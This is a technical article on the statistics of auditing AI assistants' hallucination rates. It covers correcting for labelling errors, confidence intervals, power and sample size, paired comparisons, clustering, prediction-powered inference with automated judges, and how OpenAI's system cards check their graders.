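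A corrected rate can be negative by chance or because the check sample doesn't resemble the audited answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue were negative because the specificity was estimated from three labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an automated check flagged nothing, so the correction could not recover any defects, even though human reviewers had confirmed 23. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative values with zero. This is reasonable if the auditor also publishes the interval, but a zero obtained this way is poor evidence that an assistant never fails.

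### Rechecking only the flagged answers

To save time, an auditor may ask a second expert to review only the answers marked as unsupported. If the second expert is always right, this removes every false alarm but leaves every miss. The observed rate becomes sensitivity × p, which is 12.75% for A and 8.5% for B, below their true rates of 15% and 10%. The observed gap is 4.25 points instead of 5.

Automated verifiers can raise many false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a review of 606 flagged items confirmed 284 as hallucinations and attributed 235 to verifier mistakes. The rest reflected differences between sources or versions. Removing the verifier's mistakes makes the list of hallucinations more trustworthy, but these counts don't show how many hallucinations the verifier missed.

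Human labellers can miss many hallucinations. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG*, relabelling 408 examples from RAGTruth, a widely used collection of labelled answers, increased the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. A stricter standard may explain part of the increase, but reviewing only the 86 passages originally marked could not have found the others.

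If sensitivity is the same for both assistants, one-sided rechecking preserves the ratio of their rates, so A's 12.75% is still 1.5 times B's 8.5%. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify reporting odds ratios from a judge that misses many cases but rarely raises false alarms. But if both true rates are 10% and sensitivity is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the rechecked rates are 9% and 6%, and B looks better only because the labellers missed more of its errors.

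### Rechecking a random sample of both labels

In a better design, the auditor has both the marked and the passed answers rechecked, separately for each assistant. Suppose experts marked 34 of A's 200 answers as unsupported and passed the other 166. The auditor shuffles all 34 marked answers with a random 83 of the passed ones, hides the original labels, and sends the answers to the panel. The panel confirms 26 of the 34 and finds 2 unsupported answers among the 83.

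The auditor rechecked only half of the passed answers, so each of the 2 misses found there counts twice, giving an estimated 4 in total. The corrected count is 26 + 4 = 30 unsupported answers, or 15%. Sensitivity is 26/30, or 0.87, and specificity is 162/170, or 0.95. Without this weighting, the auditor would underestimate the misses and calculate sensitivity as 26/28, or 0.93. If there are too many marked answers to recheck, the auditor can take a random sample of those too and weight it in the same way.

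The recheck covers 117 answers, which is about 60 hours of work at half an hour each. The 166 passed answers could still plausibly contain 2 to 11 unsupported ones, so A's rate among these 200 answers could be between 14% and 18.5%, even before allowing for sampling error.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* relabelled all of RAGTruth's test data without having people review every case. A language model disagreed with the original label in 1,546 cases, about 58% of the total, and two researchers reviewed all of them. They also checked 70 random cases in which the model agreed with the label, and over 98% of those labels were right. That is consistent with one mistake in 70, in which case up to about 8% of the unreviewed labels could still be wrong. An audit that finds few unsupported answers would need a larger random check, because the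 ones missed at that rate could outnumber the ones found.

### When a boundary case has no true label

Sensitivity and specificity are defined against a true label. Boundary cases have no true label, so one can fairly object that the correction cannot recover one. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and they treat the result as the truth.

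In the earlier comparison, A had 18 clear failures and 22 boundary cases, and the experts marked 30 answers as unsupported. If they marked every clear failure, the other 12 marks were on boundary cases. The accuracy of those 30 labels depends on the reference standard:

| Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: all boundary cases are unsupported | 30/40 = 0.75 | 160/160 = 1.00 | 20% |
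| Lenient: all boundary cases are supported | 18/18 = 1.00 | 170/182 = 0.93 | 9% |

The correction turns the observed 15% into an estimate of the rate the panel would have found if it had labelled every answer itself. It cannot show that the panel's rule is the right one, but it is still useful for comparing the two assistants because both rates then reflect the same standard, even if the original labellers applied different ones.

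Cochran did not resolve disagreements between two annotators and instead reported the gap under each one's labels. About 16% of the retrieval system's cited claims were unsupported according to either annotator, compared with 6% or 10% of the wiki system's, depending on the annotator. A correction would therefore aim for a gap of about 10 points with one annotator as the reference and about 6 with the other. An auditor with many boundary cases can do the same by calculating sensitivity, specificity and the corrected gap once under the strict standard and once under the lenient one.

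## How many labelled answers establish a gap

Even perfect labels leave sampling error. In the invented comparison, 200 answers from each assistant gave failure rates of 15% for A and 10% for B, but the 95% interval for the gap ran from −1.5 to 11.5 points. An auditor can narrow that interval by labelling more answers or by putting the same questions to both assistants, and can estimate beforehand how many labels each approach would need.

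### The interval for one rate

The intervals for A and B come from a normal approximation, which assumes that sampling error follows a bell curve. For a single rate, the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The approximation is unreliable when failures are rare. If experts find no unsupported answers among 100, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the assistant never fails.

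If 100 labelled answers contain no errors, the true error rate may still be about 3%, because an assistant with that rate would produce 100 clean answers about 5% of the time (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). The upper limit on the rate after n clean answers is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 clean answers.

The Wilson interval handles rare failures better. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of from the sample. With z = 1.96, the interval is:

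[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also known as Clopper–Pearson, uses the probability of each possible number of failures and needs no bell curve at all.

| Failures in 100 answers | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 15 | 8.0% to 22.0% | 9.3% to 23.3% | 8.6% to 23.5% |

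The upper limits in the first row are above 3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is a good default unless the auditor has to guarantee 95% coverage.

### The dispute over small samples

Researchers disagree about when the normal formula is good enough. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it for language-model tests in general because the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many specialised tests have too few questions for this approximation to hold. They simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that, with 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true value only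 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals and a simple Bayesian method came close to 95%.

The problem can be worse than that average suggests in an audit of a reliable assistant, because Bowyer and colleagues averaged over true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If an assistant's true failure rate is 2%, about 13% of samples of 100 answers will contain no failures, and the normal interval for each of those samples will run from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. The normal interval therefore captures the true rate only about 87% of the time.

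The disagreement is mostly about sample size. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for tests with thousands of questions, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and work at least as well at that size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that, at 500 questions, five common tests for comparing two models all had false-alarm rates within about a percentage point of the intended 5%. For A's 30 failures in 200 answers, the Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6% and the normal formula gives 10.1% to 19.9%, so the choice hardly matters here, though it would if A had failed only twice.

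Bootstrapping, another popular method, draws new samples from the observed answers thousands of times and measures how much the rate varies. It has the same weakness as the normal formula, because if none of 100 answers contains a hallucination, none of the resamples will either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against bootstrapping for samples under 100. No method suits every sample size, and Arawjo also found that a Bayesian method for small paired samples deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

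### Power and sample size

Power is the probability that an audit will detect a gap of a given size, meaning that the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, an audit with 200 separate answers from each assistant has a power of only 33%. Audits that do detect the gap will overestimate it, because the true gap is 5 points and the interval excludes zero only when the measured gap is at least about 6.5 points.

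Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The true gap then has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors wide: 1.96 to exclude zero, and another 0.84 so that bad luck hides the gap in only one audit in five. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, and the number of answers needed from each assistant is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / gap²

| True rates | Gap | Answers per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 33% and 17% | 16 points | 112 |
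| 20% and 10% | 10 points | 197 |
| 15% and 10% | 5 points | 683 |
| 10% and 5% | 5 points | 432 |
| 6% and 4% | 2 points | 1,861 |
| 2% and 1% | 1 point | 2,316 |

If each answer gets one label and takes half an hour to label, the last column also gives the total expert hours for both assistants. For 90% power, every figure rises by about a third.

Establishing a 5-point gap takes fewer labelled answers when hallucination rates are low than when they are high, because rates near zero vary less from sample to sample. But reliable assistants rarely differ by 5 points. Showing that one assistant hallucinates twice as often as another takes 197 answers from each when the rates are 20% and 10%, and almost twelve times as many when they are 2% and 1%. Experts will therefore need to label more answers to rank assistants as they improve.

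The formula can also give the smallest gap that a given sample size can reliably detect. With 200 answers from each assistant and rates around 12.5%, an audit has 80% power only for gaps of about 9 points or more. An auditor who finds no clear difference should publish this minimum gap, because otherwise readers may mistake a weak test for evidence that the assistants are equally good.

Even large automated tests often can't separate models with similar scores. Kotawala checked 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard. All seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less had too few questions for 80% power, although one test had 10,042. All 23 with gaps above 5 points had enough.

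### Putting the same questions to both assistants

In a paired design, the auditor puts the same questions to both assistants and compares them question by question. Some questions are hard for any assistant, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. Suppose that A's 30 failures and B's 20 came from the same 200 questions:

| | B unsupported | B supported |
|---|---|---|
| A unsupported | 14 | 16 |
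| A supported | 6 | 164 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 discordant questions, on which one assistant fails and the other doesn't. If the assistants were equally reliable, each of these questions would be as likely to count against A as against B, like a coin toss. Twenty-two tosses split 16 to 6 or more unevenly about 5% of the time, so the exact p-value is about 0.05.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a study of myeloma patients before and after treatment with the same split. The exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.053. The mid-p version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from each tail, gives 0.035, and the normal approximation gives 0.033. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the exact test's false-alarm rate averaged 2%, below the intended 5%, while the mid-p test's rate never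 exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against the exact test and recommend mid-p, under which the gap between A and B is significant. The auditor should choose the version before seeing the labels, since here the choice determines whether the gap counts as significant.

A confidence interval for the gap is more informative than a verdict on whether the gap is real. If d is the share of discordant questions and n is the number of questions, the standard error of the paired gap is √((d − gap²)/n). With d = 0.11, this is 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 for separate samples. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points, so the evidence favours B, but the true gap could be negligible or large.

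For 80% power, the number of questions in a paired design is:

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − gap²)]² / gap²

At these proportions, the auditor needs about 343 questions, or 686 answers. If each assistant were given different questions, the auditor would need 1,366 answers. Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a similar factor in real data, with a median of 2.15, although the factor was only 1.33 in one comparison.

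Pairing reduces the number of questions needed only if the assistants tend to fail on the same ones. If A and B failed independently, about 22% of questions would be discordant instead of 11%, and the audit would need about 690 questions, no fewer than without pairing. Two products that search different collections might fail more independently than two that search the same one.

A common shortcut is to multiply the number from the two-sample formula by 1 minus the correlation between the assistants' results. For A and B, the correlation is about 0.51, which gives roughly 330 questions. The formula must include the variance of both assistants' results. In an example from Kotawala, applying the shortcut to a formula with only one assistant's variance gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

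*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a Wilson interval for each model's hallucination rate and compares models on the same 240 samples with both Fisher's exact test and McNemar's test. McNemar's test is more suitable here because Fisher's test treats the two models' results as independent, even though they come from the same samples.

### The extra answers that labelling errors require

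Labelling errors also increase the number of answers needed to detect a gap. If labelling has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 for both assistants, A and B appear to fail on 17% and 13% of answers. With these observed rates, the two-sample formula requires about 1,250 answers per assistant instead of 683.

Labelling mistakes increase the required sample even more in a paired audit. If the mistakes on A's and B's answers are independent, many of them produce discordant labels on questions where the assistants performed equally well. The discordant share rises from 11% to about 18.5%, and the number of questions needed rises from 343 to about 910.

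False alarms account for much of the labelling required. Raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 while leaving sensitivity at 0.85 would reduce the number of labelled answers needed from 1,250 to about 900. A second expert who rechecks flagged answers could therefore save a lot of labelling, as long as the check is equally thorough for both assistants.

### Many claims from few answers

An audit may take several answers from one conversation, ask about one statute in different ways, or label ten claims in a single answer. These observations form a cluster, and they tend to pass or fail together, so each adds less information than an unrelated one. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate:

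design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. The effective sample size is the total number of observations divided by the design effect.

Ren and colleagues labelled 400 conversations with two answers each. Based on how often both answers failed, the correlation between answers in the same conversation (ρ) is about 0.56, which gives a design effect of 1.56. The 800 answers therefore provide about as much information as 510 independent ones.

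The loss is greater for claims. If 200 answers contain ten claims each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 2,000 claims are equivalent to about 540 independent ones. An auditor who treated all 2,000 as independent would publish an interval about half as wide as it should be. Longer answers would add little, because the effective number of claims can't exceed the number of answers divided by ρ, about 670 here. Repeating questions has a similar limit, the number of distinct questions divided by ρ. If ρ is 0.7, the 1,540 answers in the earlier example of 22 daily questions are equivalent to about 31 independent ones.

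The effect of clustering can vary a lot between tests. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for clustering on three language-model tests. Allowing for it made the standard error 3.05 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on another reading test with fewer questions per passage. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used maths problems generated from templates, so that problems from the same template differed only in details such as the numbers. A score based on 100 problems, one from each of 100 templates, had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

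Increasing the number of problems per template from five to ten lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike than problems from the same template, with a ρ of about 0.04. An auditor therefore needs to estimate ρ for the kind of question being audited, and Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. In the maths data, predictions from a pilot with only six source questions could be off by more than a third.

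A comparison of two assistants should use the ρ of the differences between their scores. If a badly drafted statute causes both to make errors, the differences stay small, but if only B's search system lacks a certain court's decisions, A will have an advantage on every question about that court. Even a tiny ρ matters when clusters are large. Kotawala grouped 12,032 test questions into 14 subjects of about 860 each. For one pair of models, a ρ of only 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5, which raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

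Whether subjects should count as clusters is debatable. Qiu warns that the formula fits any grouping that explains variation, including one that the design can hold constant. An auditor who draws the same share of questions from every subject that matters doesn't need to correct for clustering by subject, because the mix of subjects doesn't vary by chance. The correction is needed if the 14 subjects represent a much larger number.

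Adding new questions reduces the variance more than collecting extra answers to the same questions. In an example from Miller, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it.

### Comparing several assistants

If five assistants are equally good and the auditor tests all ten pairs at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false gap is roughly 30%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the ten gaps would need a p-value below 0.005. This raises the required sample by about 70%, from 683 to roughly 1,160 answers per assistant. For 40 comparisons, Kotawala puts the required sample at 2.11 times the uncorrected size.

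The Holm method gives the same protection but can detect more real gaps. It tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/10, the next against 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired approach to any number of models, using a single statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty.

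Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a substantial share of the gaps in a ranking non-significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine language models (36 possible pairs). After correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

An auditor who chooses one comparison in advance, such as the product a firm uses against one it might buy, doesn't need to correct that result for multiple comparisons. Searching the results by topic, language and error type for a significant gap adds comparisons, just as testing more assistants does.

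### Stopping when the result looks good

Experts label answers over weeks, so an auditor might test the gap as labels arrive and stop once it becomes significant, but each extra test increases the risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist. With five equally spaced tests, such as one after every 40 questions in a sample of 200, the false-alarm rate is about 14% instead of 5%.

The simplest solution is to fix the sample size and analyse the labels once. If stopping early would save a lot of money, the auditor can plan the five tests and require a p-value below about 0.016 at each. Other methods allow stopping at any moment, but the threshold Kotawala used for this required about 2.15 times as many questions. Stopping because the budget has run out is harmless, as long as nobody decides how much to spend by looking at the gap.

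### Showing that two assistants are equivalent

A company that wants to switch to a cheaper assistant may need to show that the new one is no less reliable than the old one. Failing to find a significant gap doesn't show this, because a small enough audit will almost never find one. The auditor must instead choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the true gap is within it.

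The usual method for showing equivalence is to calculate a 90% interval for the gap and check that it lies entirely within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out that A is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that B is. Suppose the margin is 3 points and both assistants fail on 10% of answers in separate samples of 200. The 90% interval runs from −4.9 to 4.9 points, so even identical results don't demonstrate equivalence. For 80% power, the audit would need about 1,710 answers from each assistant, or about 760 shared questions if exactly one assistant failed on 8% of them.

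The equivalence margin has to be set before the results are seen, because almost any result can look equivalent under a margin chosen afterwards. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, which have no true difference between them. An auditor could copy this check by collecting two sets of answers from one assistant and having the experts label them as if they came from two products. A clear gap between the sets would suggest a fault in the procedure.

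### Recent guidance

Official guidance has started to cover these questions, although mostly for automated tests. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends using power analysis and choosing a number of test items that balances statistical power against the budget. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US agency NIST invited comments on draft guidance until March 31, 2026. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce errors by automated judges, but such calls often leave the choice of method to the evaluator.

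NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. The second has a wider interval because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were sampled, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider population. An auditor who wants to know how an assistant will perform for its users needs the wider interval. NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question along with each system's ability. They can give narrower intervals but rely on more assumptions. NIST demonstrated them with results from 22 language models, and an audit of two assistants would have far less data for checking those assumptions.

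Arawjo cites a review of over 400 papers on AI tests in which only 16% reported any statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical testing pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. If a standard error is half the size it should be, a supposed 95% interval contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

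### Setting the size from a pilot

Suppose a law firm wants to compare two assistants, and experts have labelled both assistants' answers to 100 pilot questions. The auditor can then work out the size of the full audit in six steps.

1. Choose the smallest gap that matters. The firm would change supplier for a true difference of 5 points. The auditor should not use the gap measured in the pilot, which could easily be 5 points too high or too low.
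2. Estimate the failure rates. The firm expects true rates of about 15% and 10%. If both were around 3%, a 5-point gap would be implausible, and the firm would have to decide whether a smaller one was worth the cost of detecting it.
3. Allow for labelling errors. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the 5-point gap will appear as 4 points.
4. Count the discordant questions. The labels differ on 18 of the 100 pilot questions, which already includes the effect of labelling errors. The paired formula with d = 0.18 and a gap of 0.04 gives about 880 questions. The Wilson interval for the discordant share runs from 12% to 27%, so the number could be anywhere from about 570 to 1,310. A cautious auditor would plan for the upper half of that range or recalculate d partway through without looking at which assistant is ahead.
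5. Multiply by the design effect. If the audit asks three questions about each statute and the differences have a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.2 and the 880 becomes about 1,060. Dropping to one question per statute would remove this cost. If one assistant or the other refuses 5% of questions, the auditor should ask about 1,110 to end up with enough pairs.
6. Compare the total with the budget. Labelling both answers to a question once takes an hour, so the full audit needs about 1,060 expert hours. If the firm can pay for only 400, it can label 400 questions, and the audit will have 80% power only for true gaps of about 8 points or more.

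If 8 points is too coarse for the firm's decision, it could get more accurate labels, add a language model's labels to the expert sample, or limit the audit to the kind of question its lawyers ask most. It could also use the 400 hours to measure one assistant's failure rate instead of ranking the assistants. With 800 independent answers and an observed rate of 15%, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 18%, before allowing for labelling errors.

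## Adding automated labels to a small expert sample

A firm that can pay for only a few hundred expert labels can use a language model to label thousands of answers. This automated judge reads each answer with its retrieved sources and applies the same written rule as the experts. It makes mistakes, and using it to label more answers does not remove them. The auditor can correct for these mistakes by having experts label a random sample of the same answers.

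### Why the judge's rate is not enough

Suppose an automated judge labels 5,000 answers from one assistant and marks 18% as unsupported, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 19.1%. Experts label a separate random sample of 300 answers and find 12% unsupported, with an interval of about 8% to 16%. The judge's interval is much narrower, but it only reflects uncertainty about the share of answers this judge would mark. The share that experts would mark could be well outside it.

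An automated judge's mistakes are often biased in one direction, so they do not average out. Many of the automated methods that Valjakka and colleagues tested were strongly biased, and they agreed with the human annotator much less than a second human did (kappa between the two people was 0.81). A newer or more capable judge does not reliably fix this. Even with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the hallucination rate depended heavily on the criterion in the prompt.

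### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. They demonstrated it on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and ecology. In an audit, the expert labels are the trusted measurements and the judge's labels are the predictions. The method, PPI for short, has five steps:

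1. The judge labels a large random sample of answers. Here it marks 18% of 5,000 as unsupported.
2. Experts label a smaller random sample from the same traffic, without seeing the judge's labels. They mark 12% of 300.
3. The same judge, with the same prompt, labels those 300 answers and marks 17%.
4. The auditor counts each "unsupported" label as 1 and each "supported" label as 0, subtracts the judge's label from the experts' label for every one of the 300 answers, and takes the average. This is 12% − 17% = −5 points.
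5. The auditor adds this correction to the judge's rate on the large sample, which gives 18% − 5 = 13%.

The corrected rate is 13%, higher than the experts' 12%, because the judge marked a slightly larger share of answers as failures in the large sample than in the small one. This suggests that the experts' 300 answers happened to contain slightly fewer failures than usual.

The variance of the corrected rate is the sum of two parts:

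variance = q(1 − q)/N + (d − b²)/n

Here q is the judge's rate on the N answers in the large sample, d is the share of the n expert-labelled answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, and b is the average difference between their labels. Suppose they disagree on 27 of the 300 answers, or 9%. Only the judge marked 21 of these as unsupported, and only the experts marked the other 6.

- The judge's rate contributes 0.18 × 0.82 / 5,000 = 0.00003.
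- The correction contributes (0.09 − 0.05²) / 300 = 0.00029.

The standard error is the square root of the sum, about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval is 13% plus or minus 3.5 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 expert labels. Having the judge label 50,000 answers instead of 5,000 would reduce the margin only to 3.4 points.

Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so a poor judge makes the interval wide but not invalid.

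### How accurate the judge has to be

The 300 expert labels alone give a margin of 3.7 points, so adding this judge barely narrows it. The last column below shows how many expert labels would give the same margin without a judge, assuming experts find 12% unsupported.

| Labels used | Corrected rate | Margin | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 expert labels only | 12% | 3.7 points | 300 |
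| Plus a judge that disagrees on 15% | 13% | 4.5 points | 200 |
| Plus a judge that disagrees on 9% | 13% | 3.5 points | 330 |
| Plus a judge that disagrees on 3% | 13% | 2.2 points | 850 |

The last row uses a different judge, because two sets of labels whose averages differ by 5 points must disagree on at least 5% of answers. This judge marks 14% of the large sample and 13% of the small one. At half an hour per answer, it saves the experts about 275 hours, compared with about 15 hours for the judge that disagrees with them on 9% of answers.

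A 9% disagreement rate with the experts is only slightly better than the 12% that a judge would get by marking every answer as supported. If experts found just 2% of answers unsupported, marking every answer as supported would give a disagreement rate of 2%, and a real judge would have to do better than that to narrow the interval. Automated labels therefore become harder to benefit from as assistants improve.

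The second row of the table shows that a poor judge can leave the auditor worse off than with expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by giving the judge's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected rate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the small sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the expert labels. The data determine the best weight, which is close to 0.5 for the judge that disagrees with the experts 9% of the time. The corrected rate is then 12.5% with a margin of 2.9 points, about the same margin as 500 expert labels would give on their own. The adjustment needs no extra labels and is worth using by default, although the best weight is uncertain when there are very few expert labels.

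An auditor can also use these formulas to plan the expert work. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) takes the number of automated labels as given and calculates how many trusted labels a study needs. For a margin of 2 points in this example, the auditor would need about 1,010 expert labels without a judge, 630 with the half-weighted judge, and 370 with the judge that disagrees on 3%. If the auditor treated the judge's labels as expert labels, 5,000 automated labels would seem more than enough. The paper warns that this shortcut overstates power and leads to samples that are too small.

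### When the expert sample is not random

The correction assumes that the experts' sample resembles the large one. This assumption fails if auditors reuse an old set of labelled answers in which failures are overrepresented. Suppose that 40% of the answers in such a set are unsupported, and that the judge has the same sensitivity (0.83) and specificity (0.92) as on the random 300. The judge would then miss more unsupported answers than it would wrongly flag supported ones, so the correction would change from −5 points to about +2. The PPI estimate would be about 20% instead of 13%.

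Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. It uses only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so it gives 13.3% with either set of expert labels. But with the random 300, its margin is 4.6 points, wider than the margin from the expert labels alone. It also depends on the judge being equally accurate on both kinds of answer, which may not be true if the old set contains unusually difficult cases. A new random sample with PPI is the better choice if the auditor can afford one.

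The 300 answers should not be the ones the auditor used to write or choose the judge's prompt. A prompt that performs best on those answers will usually do a little worse on others, so reusing them would make the disagreement rate look too low.

### Comparing two assistants

An auditor comparing two assistants needs a separate expert sample for each. Suppose the same judge labels answers from A and B:

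| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on 5,000 answers | 18% | 14% |
| Judge's rate on 300 answers | 17% | 13% |
| Experts' rate on the same 300 | 12% | 12% |
| Correction | −5 points | −1 point |
| Corrected rate | 13% | 13% |

The 4-point gap in the judge's labels disappears when each assistant's rate is corrected separately, even though its margin of only 1.4 points makes it look conclusive. If the auditor had checked only A's answers and applied the −5 points to both assistants, the rates would have been 13% and 9%. The gap would still have been 4 points, because applying the same correction to both rates never changes the difference between them.

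The separate corrections make the comparison less precise. If the judge disagrees with the experts on 5% of B's answers, the corrected gap is zero with a margin of 4.4 points. Asking both assistants the same questions can reduce that margin, because the auditor can then calculate the correction to the gap question by question, and mistakes the judge makes on both answers cancel.

Fiedler recommends that auditors publish the judge's Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) for each system, and the difference between the two indices with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, a shared correction is hard to defend, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that a shared correction is safe. Suppose the judge caught 30 of 36 unsupported answers from each assistant but wrongly marked 21 of A's supported answers and 9 of B's as unsupported. The index is 0.75 for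 A and 0.80 for B, and the interval for the difference runs from about −0.13 to 0.22. This interval includes zero, so the check would not have detected a problem, even though a shared correction leaves a false gap of 4 points.

Small mistakes matter most when two systems are nearly equal. Fiedler found that even a modest remaining bias could make the worse system appear better in a comparison on mathematics questions.

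The choice of judge can also cause unequal errors, for example if the judge and one of the assistants use the same underlying model. Valjakka and colleagues marked cases where a model had judged its own answers and did not base their main conclusions on them.

### After an update

A correction applies to one version of the judge and one version of the product. Suppose an updated version of the judge marks 15% of the same 5,000 answers as hallucinated instead of 18%. With the old correction of −5 points, the corrected rate would fall from 13% to 10%, even though the answers have not changed.

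If only the judge has changed, the auditor can renew the correction without new expert labels by running the new version on the 300 answers that experts have already labelled, provided that the answers and their sources are still on file. If the assistant has changed, experts need to label a new random sample, because the judge's results on the old answers don't show how accurately it labels the new ones. In Li's study of coding agents, reusing a judge's error rates from older versions made the measured difference much less accurate.

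Companies sometimes update products without announcing it, so an auditor who tracks an assistant for months should keep adding expert labels. Small batches can reveal only large changes. With 50 answers a month and 9% disagreement, the margin on each month's correction is about 8 points.

### What to publish with a corrected rate

Readers cannot judge a corrected rate without knowing how the auditor corrected it. Fiedler's checklist for reporting this includes the correction method, the size of the expert-labelled set, whether several systems shared that set, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals. It also includes which sources of random variation the corrected rate's interval covers. An interval might account for the choice of answers but not for the choice of expert sample or for the judge labelling the same answer differently on two runs.

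Lee and colleagues provide software that calculates a corrected rate with an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both samples. They also suggest starting with a small pilot, such as ten answers with each true label, to decide how to divide the remaining expert work between supported and unsupported answers.

Publishing the uncorrected rate and the table of agreements and disagreements between the judge and the experts would also help, because a reader who distrusts the judge could then use the expert labels alone.

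### How OpenAI measures factual errors

OpenAI tests its models on prompts based on real ChatGPT conversations and reports the results in the system cards it publishes for new models. These tests measure correctness rather than support, but the same questions about the judge apply.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports factual error rates on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access, called the grader, checked the answers for errors. By its labels, the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower for GPT-5's thinking model than for the older o3. People independently assessed claims that the grader had extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

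This is useful evidence that the grader can find errors, but it is not enough to correct a rate. If two sets of labels disagree on 25 of 100 claims, their error rates could be nearly identical or 25 points apart, depending on the direction of the disagreements. The card does not report agreement for each model separately, so the grader might have been stricter with one than with another. Inspecting only disagreements also misses errors that both the grader and the people overlooked. And if the grader was more accurate than the people, correcting its rate towards their labels would have made the rate less accurate. A panel that settled the true label for a random sample of claims from each model would have avoided both problems.

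Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again used representative prompts and a grader with web access. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. The section on hallucinations describes no new human check. When the rate is this low, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real errors. If people disagreed with the grader on 25% of 300 randomly chosen claims, the correction alone could have a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points. The earlier card's 75% agreement may not apply to the newer test, but the update gives no other figure for the grader's accuracy.

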